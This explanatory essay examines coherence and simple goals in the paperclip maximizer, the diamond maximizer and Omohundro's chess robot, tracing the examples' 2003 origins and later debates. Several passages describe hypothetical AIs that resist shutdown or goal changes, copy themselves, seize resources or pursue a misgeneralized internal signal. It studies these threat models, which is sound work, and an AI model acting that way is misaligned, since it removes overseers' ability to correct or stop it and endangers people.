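# Coherence and Simple Goals in the Paperclip Maximizer and Similar Examples

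## What do "coherent" and "simple" mean when said of an agent's goals?

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Writers on the risks of advanced AI use it to show how a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could destroy humanity, since people and everything they depend on are made of matter it could turn into paperclips.

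The same writers often treat the paperclip maximizer as an example of a *coherent* agent, roughly one whose choices fit together. Its goal is also simple, since a few words describe everything it wants. But an agent can be coherent without having simple goals, or have simple goals without being coherent. Showing this takes some terms from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together.

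### Preference, utility and coherence

An agent, usually a person but possibly a machine, prefers one option to another when it considers the first more desirable or more worth choosing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Many economists equate preference with choice, while most philosophers treat it as a judgment that explains the choice.

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. For someone who would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Once choices involve risk, the gaps between the numbers start to matter. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over every outcome the act might have, of the probability of that outcome times its utility:

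EU(act) = Σ P(outcome) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella yields 4.4 and taking it yields 4, so the walker should leave it at home.

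John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, worked out what an agent's preferences must be like for a utility function of this kind to exist. They set down four conditions, or axioms, on preferences between gambles:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A.
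- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, the agent finds some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of the same third outcome does not change which of them the agent prefers.

According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, and the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer, but once those two values are chosen, the agent's preferences over gambles determine all the others.

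An agent is coherent if its preferences fit together in this way. AI Impacts uses the word in the same sense in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), where to "be coherent" is to follow the axioms. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires the Completeness axiom, since an agent may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. The Continuity axiom seems wrong to people who say they would never risk death for $10, although they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

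The theorem does not determine what an agent values, even if we accept every axiom. The utility function may assign utility to paperclips, human welfare, the beauty of gardens or all of them together. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) points out in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that an argument for coherence does not establish which things to value or how much to value them relative to each other. It rules out only certain combinations of preferences.

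### What the paperclip maximizer combines

Yudkowsky gives a more exact definition in *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong. The machine's utility is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The machine leaves its utility function alone because it expects that changing the function would lead to fewer paperclips. An agent that fits this description is coherent and has one final goal, which has a short description, can never be fully satisfied, and stays the same over time. Of these properties, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require only coherence.

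An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake. The paperclip maximizer has one final goal, which is paperclips. It also seeks energy, matter and scientific knowledge, but only as means to paperclips, so these do not count as final goals. A coherent agent can have many final goals, because a single utility function can cover any number of them. Yudkowsky says explicitly that utility is not a separate thing for an agent to pursue in place of what it already wanted. One could drop the abstract unit and measure the value of everything against a familiar pleasure, such as ten seconds of watching a cat chase a laser pointer.

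The number of goals an agent has depends partly on how one describes them, since the whole weighted mixture could also be called "one goal". A workable test is that an agent has more than one goal if it can face a choice between more of one thing it wants for its own sake and more of another.

A goal is simple if it has a short description, regardless of how many goals the agent has. An agent that wants as much gold and silver as possible, valued equally by weight, has two goals and a very short description of them, while an agent that wants only to reproduce a particular national library, letter for letter, has one goal that takes millions of pages to state. The length of a description also depends on the language used. "Paperclip" is one word to an English speaker who already knows what paperclips are, but a programmer would have to spell out that knowledge for a machine. Diamond is easier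 to define, as a lattice in which each carbon atom bonds to four others, so researchers chose it for a related problem, the diamond maximizer.

The paperclip maximizer is insatiable because its utility is defined as linear in paperclips, so the trillionth counts for as much as the first. A coherent agent need not value anything this way. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that money has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further coin is worth less to its owner than the one before. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, but a pauper could not. A paperclip agent's utility could go further and stop rising altogether at 100 paperclips. The agent would place no value on the hundred-and-first, but it would still be coherent and have one goal with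 a short description.

The axioms also apply to an agent's preferences at a given time, and do not require tomorrow's preferences to match today's. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* illustrates this with Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then has very different goals. Human Alice and werewolf Alice could each be coherent, but over a month they waste much effort because one turns a switch on and the other turns it off. Each therefore has a reason to restrain the other, or to agree on a compromise utility function. The paperclip maximizer has a similar reason to protect its goal, but coherence alone does not give it the ability to foresee and control changes to itself, which it would need to act on that reason.

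Readers also easily assume that the agent in the example has a goal slot, a distinct part of its mind that holds its goal and that the rest of its thinking serves. This assumption concerns the mind's design, not its preferences. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, predicts that the first artificial minds will lack such a part and will be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" by default. He describes the diamond maximizer as one attempt to direct researchers' attention to the difficulty of organizing a mind around something like a goal slot. He still expects a full superintelligence to end up oriented around a particular goal, at least in its behaviour, but doesn't argue for this view in the post.

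Coherent behaviour doesn't show that an agent has a goal slot. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert succeeds, his choices will look as though he put a consistent price on a life (setting aside options too large for his budget). He might fund everything that saves a life for less than $500,000 and reject everything that costs more. Yet he may never have thought of such a figure, and may even consider it taboo to do so. Having a goal slot doesn't guarantee coherence either, since a programmer could give a machine a file labelled "goals" and fill it with contradictory preferences.

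### Two goals and no incoherence

Suppose that an agent has 100 units of resource to divide between paperclips and gardens. It wants both for their own sake, and its utility function is

U = √p + 2√g

where p is the amount it spends on paperclips, g is the amount it spends on gardens, and p + g = 100. The square roots give both goals diminishing returns, and the 2 gives gardens more weight.

Utility rises at a rate of 1/(2√p) per unit of resource put into paperclips and 1/√g per unit put into gardens. If the rates differ, the agent can do better by moving some resource to the goal with the higher rate, so at the best division they must be equal. That gives √g = 2√p, so g = 4p. Since the total is 100, the agent puts 20 units into paperclips and 80 into gardens, for a utility of √20 + 2√80, or about 22.4. An even split would give about 21.2, gardens alone 20, and paperclips alone 10.

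This agent is fully coherent. If it ranks gambles by the expected value of U, then by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem it satisfies all four axioms. Suppose, for example, that it is offered a coin toss for 200 units or nothing in place of its 100. With 200 units it would spend 40 and 160, for a utility of about 31.6. The toss therefore has an expected utility of about 15.8, which is less than the utility of its current 100, so the agent declines. A series of trades with certain outcomes also cannot return it to its starting point with less than it had, because it accepts a trade only if its expected utility rises.

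The mixed result comes from the square roots, not from coherence. With U = p + 2g, the agent would still be coherent and have two goals, but it would spend all 100 units on gardens. An onlooker might wrongly conclude that it cared only about gardens.

Dividing resources also differs from internal conflict. A comment under Soares's post describes a hypothetical AI that sets out to make water and then discovers that water comes in a heavy and a light form. If part of the system wants one form and part wants the other, it may spend its resources repeatedly undoing its own work. Or it may decide, on reflection, to put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into light water. Like the division between paperclips and gardens, this split serves two ends without waste.

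### One goal and a money pump

Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and always prefers a larger batch to a smaller one of the same colour. It also prefers red batches to blue, blue to green, and green to red, in each case strongly enough to give up one paperclip for the swap. It starts with 100 red paperclips. It trades them for 99 green ones, then trades those for 98 blue ones, and then trades those for 97 red ones. It now has three fewer red paperclips than it started with, and its preferences would lead it to make the same trades again.

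No utility function can represent these preferences, because red would need a higher number than blue, blue a higher number than green, and green a higher number than red. The agent violates Transitivity, and the trades that exploit it are called a money pump. The agent's preferences favour each trade, but the series leaves it worse off than if it had kept what it started with. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a professor who pays a dean $20 for each of three changes of contract and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer. The loss can be anything the agent cares about, which for this agent would naturally be paperclips.

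An agent that knew all three offers in advance could avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. At the last offer it would exchange blue for red, so accepting blue would leave it with a depleted red batch. It prefers green to that, so it stops after one swap. Gustafsson accepts that foresight blocks the standard money pump, but he constructs a version that works even on an agent with foresight. In a paperclip version, the exploiter first offers to end the trading and leave the agent its red batch, for a fee of one paperclip. If the agent declines, the exploiter offers to exchange red for blue at no charge, and if it declines again, red for green. The agent foresees that it would accept green at the final offer, and so would accept blue at the offer before. It prefers the red batch less one paperclip to the blue batch, so it pays the fee, although refusing every offer would have left it with all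 100 red paperclips.

A different reply is that the agent got something for its paperclips. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a traveller who pays an airline to go somewhere and come home. The traveller wanted the trip, so nobody has exploited them. Likewise, if the paperclip agent valued owning each colour in turn, the trades might be worth the three paperclips it gave up. Gustafsson restricts this reply by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Without some such restriction, any behaviour would fit some utility function. The reply does not apply to the example here, which assumes that the agent cares only about the batch it ends up with.

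One could also object that an agent with views about colour has more than one concern. Colour is a feature of the paperclips it wants and not a further thing it wants for its own sake, but the point does not depend on that. The Allais paradox, which the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in 1953, involves only money. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and people choose between two options in each of two situations:

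| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1, safe option | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Situation 1, risky option | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Situation 2, safer option | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Situation 2, riskier option | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

Many people take the safe $2,400 in situation 1 and the riskier option in situation 2. Tickets 35–100 pay the same whichever option one takes, so they don't affect either comparison. If u is the utility of a sum of money, the choice in situation 1 requires 34u($2,400) to be greater than u($0) + 33u($2,500), and the choice in situation 2 requires it to be smaller. No utility function for money can satisfy both. These choices violate Independence, though some people defend them as perfectly reasonable. Whether or not they are reasonable, they show that people who consider only sums of money can still fail to be coherent.

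Agents with several goals can be incoherent too. Yudkowsky gives the example of another Alice, who likes both apples and oranges and starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then trades one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends with one orange and five apples, three fewer apples than she started with. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them at two and three, so no consistent price explains her trades.

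Coherence and the number of goals therefore vary independently:

| | One final goal | Several final goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | The paperclip maximizer, which always takes the option with more expected paperclips | The agent that spends 20 units on paperclips and 80 on gardens |
| **Incoherent** | The agent that pays paperclips to go from red to green to blue and back to red | Alice, who buys oranges for four apples and sells them for two or three |

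## What were the paperclip and diamond maximizers introduced to show?

The two earliest known texts about the paperclip maximizer, both from 2003, use it to argue that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still want something people find worthless. They have little to do with coherence. The diamond maximizer came later, as a research problem. It leaves out the complexity of human values so that researchers can see what remains difficult without it.

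### The texts of 2003

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky described the kind of hostile AI that worried him in a post to the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed future technology. He expected such machines to have none of the qualities then under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", and wrote that he would have been less disturbed if he had expected them to have others. He added that this project seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our whole moral outlook. A machine could lack that outlook and still reason just as well.

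In the same thread, Yudkowsky gave AIXI-tl, a theoretical program devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as an example of a system that would be superhumanly effective, hostile and not sentient. AIXI-tl picks whichever actions it expects to earn the most reward, which makes it roughly a coherent agent, but he did not cite it to illustrate coherence.

The second text, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), lists eight ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies. One is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. For example, a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no wish to rebel. It could also have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. Bostrom uses these examples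 to show that the range of possible motives is wide, and he does not suggest that the paperclip goal is likely.

He returns to paperclips when he discusses the risks of building superintelligence. One danger he describes is that well-meaning programmers could get the design of the machine's goals badly wrong. The machine might then turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

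The paper does not use the terms "coherence" or "utility function". Bostrom comes closest to the subject when he argues that a superintelligence would keep the goal it started with, because giving it up would make that goal less likely to be achieved. He accepts that this may not hold for humans, whose drives compete and who may have no top goal, but argues that it holds for a machine with "a clearly identified top goal", and he recommends building superintelligence that way.

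This condition, like Soares's goal slot, concerns how a mind is organized. It is stricter than the argument requires. The agent that divides its resources between paperclips and gardens has no single top goal in the ordinary sense, but it would also expect to do worse by its present utility function if its goals changed.

Bostrom uses the argument to reassure readers that a superintelligence that starts out friendly would want to stay friendly. Friendliness is a single top goal in his scheme, but he leaves open exactly what it means and how a machine should divide its goodwill among people and other creatures. So the safe and dangerous machines in this paper both have a single top goal, but only the dangerous machine's goal is simple.

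It is not settled who thought of the example first. Yudkowsky's message was public more than four months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, which ran from 28 July to 2 August. But Bostrom must have written the paper some time before the conference, possibly before March. He cites two of Yudkowsky's works for other points and credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky mentions paperclips in passing, without presenting them as a new idea, which might mean that the example was already in circulation.

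Yudkowsky believes that he wrote about it earlier still. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find a message he remembered sending. In it, people lose control of an AI's utility function, and tiny molecules shaped like paperclips are the most efficient way to fulfil it. Nobody seems to have found the message. A search of the archives of Extropians and SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky founded, found no mention of paperclips before March 2003.

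The Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, has changed its account of where the paperclip maximizer came from. According to the edit history of its wiki entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the entry first credited Bostrom, then conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom "circa 2003", and finally Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. The evidence fits all three accounts, as well as the possibility that Bostrom and Yudkowsky arrived at the example independently.

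### The argument about intelligence

The claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal is now known as the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky defends it at length in a podcast conversation with the writer Sam Harris, published as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

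Yudkowsky asks us to imagine that a visitor from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would work out how to make a great many. They would keep growing food so that they could go on making paperclips, and they would do scientific research to find better methods. None of this would require them to become less intelligent. He then claims that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as effective as a civilization that made them for the payment.

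A sceptic could accept the first half of this but reject the second. The paid civilization wants the resources for other things, and would stop making paperclips if the payments stopped. An intelligent agent with no further purpose might reflect on its goal, see that paperclips are pointless, and lose interest.

Yudkowsky replies that the machine never needs to consider whether paperclips are worthwhile. It needs to answer two factual questions: how many paperclips a given plan would produce, and which plan would produce a very large number of them. A system that repeatedly looks for such a plan and carries it out is a paperclip maximizer, even if it also knows everything about what is good.

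This is a good argument that such a machine is possible, but it gives no reason to think anyone is likely to build one. Yudkowsky also accepts that some agents, including humans, change their values as they become smarter.

The paperclip maximizer is coherent, but the argument doesn't depend on its coherence. An agent that wanted both paperclips and staples, in some fixed proportion, would illustrate the same thesis. So would a slightly incoherent agent. A superintelligence that occasionally lost a few paperclips by trading red ones for green, green for blue, and blue back for red would still be far more intelligent than we are and still want something worthless.

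A single trivial goal makes the example easier to grasp. According to the Alignment Forum entry, paperclips suit the example because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer and because paperclips carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Yudkowsky says in the MIRI transcript that paperclips stand for anything that is worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective", meaning that even someone willing to find value in very alien things, including things we don't yet understand, would find none in paperclips.

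### A goal that someone specified, or one that nobody chose

A machine could end up with a worthless goal in more than one way, and people have disagreed about which way the paperclip maximizer was meant to illustrate.

In one reading, people give the machine a bad goal and it does what that goal requires. Researchers call this an outer alignment failure. People may ask for paperclips, or for something that sounds better but leaves out much of what they care about. The Alignment Forum gives the example of an AI that aims to eliminate cancer, which it could do by instantly vaporizing every human.

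In the other reading, people aim at a reasonable goal and the machine acquires a different one. This is easier to picture with systems that learn. Developers adjust such a system automatically until its behaviour scores well on some measure, rather than writing a goal into it, and whatever then guides the system is a product of those adjustments. Suppose developers train a system to please its users, but it comes to pursue some internal signal that usually accompanies a pleased user. The two goals lead to the same behaviour during training, but a much more capable version might find a way to produce the signal without any users. Researchers call this kind of mismatch an inner alignment failure.

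Better wording might prevent the failure in the first reading but wouldn't help with the second, because there the machine isn't pursuing the goal the developers had in mind, however well they expressed it.

They also differ in what they assume about simplicity. If someone tells a machine to make paperclips, its goal is simple because the instruction was short. A goal that emerges from training could be very complicated, even if the object that best satisfies it is small and simple. Yudkowsky described the example in the second way on Twitter in December 2018, as a machine with a utility function that looks random to us and whose "maximum utility per gram happens to be tiny molecular structures resembling a paperclip".

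He had given Harris a similar account earlier that year. In the MIRI transcript he complains that people retelling the original scenario had turned it into a story about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. He argues that the first general AI will come from a research laboratory dedicated to building one, and that the people there will not be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He is worried because it is technically difficult to give an AI a particular set of goals and to get it to keep them and carry them out in the real world. If people fail at this, the AI does something random instead.

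On 27 October 2022 Yudkowsky complained again on Twitter, calling the lesson people usually draw from the example "false and not valuable". By April 2023 editors had renamed the wiki entry after "squiggles", meaningless molecular shapes that nobody would ask a factory to make. In a historical note, they added that many people had taken the example to be about outer alignment, but that Yudkowsky had since said he meant inner alignment.

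Some readers objected that the familiar paperclip factory story has lessons of its own, whatever its author first intended. They have a point, because the story illustrates the real difficulty that a capable machine may do what its goal literally says in a way its designers would hate. The story is still a poor forecast, since Yudkowsky is surely right that no laboratory will set out to fill the universe with paperclips.

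The new title also fits the entry poorly. The Alignment Forum text still describes a machine with "one simple goal of maximizing the number of paperclips". The similar thought experiments it lists all involve goals that a person might plausibly specify, such as eliminating cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis or increasing the number of smiles.

The surviving texts from 2003 give the later account little support. Yudkowsky doesn't explain in his message how the machine got its paperclip goal, so the message fits either reading. He writes about manufacturing paperclips and doesn't mention molecular shapes. Bostrom doesn't explain where the goal comes from in his first passage either. In his second, programmers make a mistake in "designing" a goal system, which is closer to the specified-goal reading, and soon afterwards he warns that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence,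 because we might get it. But nobody in his example asks for paperclips. The programmers mean well, and Bostrom doesn't say what their mistake is.

Yudkowsky's account of what he first meant rests on his memory of a message that mentioned molecules shaped like paperclips. If someone found that message, it would support his account. The wiki's editors seem to have reached a similar view. An early version of their note stated as fact that "the originally intended lesson was of inner alignment failure", and a later edit attributed this to Yudkowsky.

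### The diamond maximizer

The paperclip maximizer would cause a disaster by succeeding at its goal, whereas the diamond maximizer is a machine that researchers would like to know how to design, at least on paper. *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment and mathematics, poses the problem of describing a program that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible if run on a powerful enough computer.

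The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to (share electrons with) exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The program's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way over the whole history of the universe, as measured by a clock travelling with each atom. Like the paperclip maximizer's goal, this is a single, insatiable goal with a short description.

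The program may use as much computing power as it needs, on a computer far larger than anyone could build. The problem is therefore to specify what the program should calculate, rather than to make the calculations fast enough. According to Arbital, nobody knows how to specify this even for diamonds.

The simple goal separates the difficulty of defining a goal from other difficulties. If researchers fail to design a machine that promotes human welfare, they may not know whether the cause was the difficulty of defining welfare or something else. A definition of diamond that no one could dispute ought to remove the first possibility. Researchers also shouldn't have to worry that the highest-scoring outcome will be something they never thought of and wouldn't recognize as diamond. Any remaining difficulty would arise even for a machine with a simple goal, and presumably for one with more complicated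 goals too.

Several difficulties remain. The program has to keep pursuing diamond if it modifies itself or builds other machines to help it. It has to understand that it runs on a physical computer, which an accident could destroy. It may also have to deal with other agents that can predict what it will do. Arbital therefore describes an easier version, the "unreflective" diamond maximizer, which runs on a computer outside the ordinary physical world and meets no agents like itself. That seems to leave the problem of getting the program to identify diamonds in its own picture of the world.

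None of this predicts that an advanced AI will want diamonds, or any other single thing. The research method would work equally well if every AI ever built had thousands of goals. It does assume that diamonds are a much easier target than human values. One commenter on the entry is sceptical that making diamonds is much easier than "what we really care about".

### What counts as carbon?

An ontology here is the set of basic things that a model of the world contains, such as atoms or quantum fields. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* shows how even a goal as clear as maximizing diamonds can lose its meaning when an agent's ontology changes.

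It begins with AIXI, of which AIXI-tl is a finite version. AIXI considers every possible computer program that might predict its next sensor readings, and gives more weight to simpler programs that have predicted well so far. One of these programs might contain a perfect model of the world, down to the atom. But AIXI uses the programs only for their predictions, and there is no general rule for finding which parts of them represent diamonds. Having AIXI seek pictures of diamonds wouldn't help either, because it could take control of its webcam and show itself pictures.

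Arbital therefore describes a program called AIXI-atomic, whose designers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. The program can only model universes of indivisible atoms. Each atom has a number for its type, with 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. This makes diamond easy to count. The program counts the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and it chooses the action with the highest expected count.

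AIXI-atomic then observes the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A human who wanted diamonds would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would keep wanting diamonds. AIXI-atomic cannot draw this conclusion, because none of the models it can consider contains a proton. The simplest explanation available to it is that the universe is made of indivisible atoms and contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the program's webcam.

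The program therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the simulation. It is not obvious what this would lead it to do in our universe, but there is no reason to expect it to produce much diamond here.

AIXI-atomic is coherent because it always picks the action with the highest expected utility under one utility function that never changes. It also has a single, simple goal and all the computing power it could need. It fails to make diamonds because its goal refers to indivisible carbon atoms, which do not exist.

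Today's designers could start from quantum physics instead, but later discoveries might overturn that too. An AI with realistic computing power would probably face the problem well before discovering new physics. It could not model an aeroplane atom by atom, so it would think about wings when designing one and about atoms when doing chemistry. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, its old goal might no longer refer to them. The AI could ask its programmers, but only if its definition of "programmer" also survived the change. If that definition describes programmers as made of carbon atoms, the AI may be unable to find any.

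Suppose someone solves this part of the problem, so that the program can replace its old idea of carbon with one stated in terms of protons and neutrons. It would then learn that most carbon atoms have six neutrons, but carbon-14 atoms have eight, which makes them heavier, though they form the same kinds of chemical bonds. This raises the question of whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond. The definition in the *Diamond maximizer* entry settles this case by allowing any number of neutrons, but only because whoever wrote it already knew about neutrons. AIXI-atomic's designers could not have anticipated the question.

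Arbital compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees. Our idea of a person developed from experience with whole human minds. Once we know that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have only some of the parts humans have, we can't use that idea to decide what to think about chimpanzees.

How the program counts carbon-14 can change what it does. Suppose one plan would produce 100 million atoms of ordinary diamond, and another would produce 80 million plus a separate crystal of 40 million carbon-14 atoms. If carbon-14 counts in full, the second plan is better, by 120 million to 100 million. If it doesn't count, the first is better, by 100 million to 80 million. If each carbon-14 atom counts as half, the plans are equally good. All three rules give the same count for any diamond made of ordinary carbon, and an agent that consistently followed any one of them would be coherent.

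## How did single-goal examples come to stand for coherent agents in general?

"The Basic AI Drives", a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, uses a machine with one narrow task to illustrate a general argument about rational agents with utility functions. It opens by asking whether building a chess-playing robot could do any harm, and argues that the robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. Much of the later writing on AI risk also illustrates general arguments about rational agents with a machine that has a single goal.

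### Chess and checkers

Omohundro gave a talk on the paper in 2008 and published a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*, in 2009. In it, he predicts that the chess robot will try to stop anyone who wants to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources. He says it will behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

He then introduces the utility function for a quite different purpose. One might describe a simple goal like chess directly, he says, but "realistic situations will have conflicting goals". If we also want the robot to play checkers, it has to decide which game to play at any moment, so it needs a way to weigh one against the other. A utility function provides this. In the simplest case it might be

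U = a × (games of chess) + b × (games of checkers)

where a and b are the weights the robot gives to the two games. Omohundro warns that an agent with circular preferences, say for Memphis over New York, New York over Chicago, and Chicago over Memphis, would waste its resources driving in circles.

Omohundro introduced the utility function because a machine might have more than one goal, but a few minutes later his example involves only chess (b = 0). He argues that AIs will protect themselves, because a robot that someone has switched off or destroyed "plays no more games of chess", which is a very bad outcome by its own standards. The argument would work just as well if b were positive, since a destroyed robot plays no checkers either. But Omohundro doesn't mention this, and a listener could easily conclude that a machine with a utility function has only one goal, such as playing chess.

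The talk also links coherence to the idea of a goal slot. Omohundro expects nearly all sufficiently powerful AIs to converge on the same architecture, one with an explicit utility function. Programmers may at first leave a machine's goals implicit in an algorithm, but a machine that expects to modify itself will want to state them clearly so that its later versions keep pursuing them.

The other is stability, since the machine will also protect its utility function from change. Omohundro allows three exceptions. A machine could have a strange utility function that rewards it for spending time with a different one. It could delete parts of the function that it never expects to use, to save storage. Or it could give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking it would harm the machine itself, and let its rivals know, to deter them from harming it. In all three cases the machine changes its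 utility function because the change scores better under its present one. So even in 2008, Omohundro did not think that a coherent agent must always keep the same goals.

Omohundro used checkers again five years later, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). He describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible. The robot resists being made to play checkers as well, because time spent on checkers is time away from chess. Checkers is now a threat to the robot's utility function, whereas in the talk it was the reason for having one. The two passages don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the second would learn that a rational agent defends its one goal against all others.

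In a related paper, Omohundro called his chess robot's goal simplistic and observed that most people have a much richer set of goals, and balance narrow ones like chess against broader humanitarian ones. Later, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the argument to the claim that if you want to play good chess, and you can't play when you are turned off, you should try to stay on. This version keeps the single goal but doesn't mention a utility function.

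Critics responded to what the examples emphasized. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, takes the paper to be about systems that will sacrifice anything that stands in the way of a "narrowly defined goal". This is a fair summary of the chess robot, but it misses the passage in the talk about weighing one goal against another. The post's author had come across the paper through a popular article on the news site Vox.

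### "Any goal" and "one goal"

Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in the paper "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. He also defends instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

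Neither claim limits an agent to one goal. "Any goal" describes the range of agents that could exist, and some of those agents want many things. But readers can easily take the phrase to mean that each agent has exactly one goal, especially when the example that follows is a machine that wants only paperclips.

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, seems to have taken single-goal examples to represent coherent agents in general. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that instrumental convergence assumes an agent with "a rigidly defined goal or utility function" that determines all its decisions, and he gives paperclip production as the example. By joining the two terms with "or", he treats having a utility function and having one rigid goal as the same thing. He then describes the agent in these scenarios as a "unitary optimizer"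 with one overriding goal.

Stamps served much the same purpose as paperclips. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, described a machine that works out which action would bring in the most stamps and takes it. Soares used a stamp-collecting robot to argue that a machine can care about the outside world and not just about a counter in its own memory. Omohundro had made the same distinction in 2008, with a chess robot that might add wins to its record without playing any games. Soares's point would hold equally well for a robot that collected stamps, coins and shells, but that example would take longer to explain.

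One LessWrong commenter complained that people there commonly used the word "agent" for something that rigidly pursues a single goal as though it were infinitely important. The post's author replied that an idealized agent's goal could be much more complex than human preferences: "There's no limit to the subtleties you can pack into a utility function."

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, later argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that predictions of disaster rest on a hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" (quoted in thezvi, *On The Adolescence of Technology*). Fortune (2026) dates the essay to 26 January 2026. He thinks experience with real models has shown otherwise, and writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from the human writing in their training data (quoted in Lockwood's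 notes on the essay).

This evidence counts against "single" and "narrow" but not "coherent", because an agent can have a vast range of motivations and still weigh them consistently. Amodei later uses the word differently. In the version of the argument he finds plausible, some AI behaviour will be coherent, focused and persistent, and he says that AI systems' "long-term coherence" increases as they take on longer tasks. Here coherence seems to mean keeping at a long task without losing track of it. He has dropped the single, narrow goal but kept something he calls coherence, which shows that he doesn't need the three adjectives to go together.

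MIRI called the essay's description of the argument a common misconception and quoted Yudkowsky's explanation of why the example has one goal. He says that people discussed a superintelligence that wants one thing because it is "just easier to explain the mechanics", and because one that wants two things, or a hundred, leads to exactly the same results. In his words, the number of things the machine wants has "zero relevance to anything". That claim is much stronger than saying that paperclips are a convenient example, and people dispute whether humans would fare equally badly in every case.

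Yudkowsky also sketches a fuller version, in which the machine values an action at 2 for each expected paperclip, 3 for each staple and 1,000 for each giant mechanical clock, with a hundred other terms, which "all asymptote at different rates", meaning they level off towards a limit. If they didn't level off, the machine might turn all its metal into whichever product gave the most utility per gram. It would then seem to have one goal, like the agent that valued gardens at a constant rate and spent everything on them.

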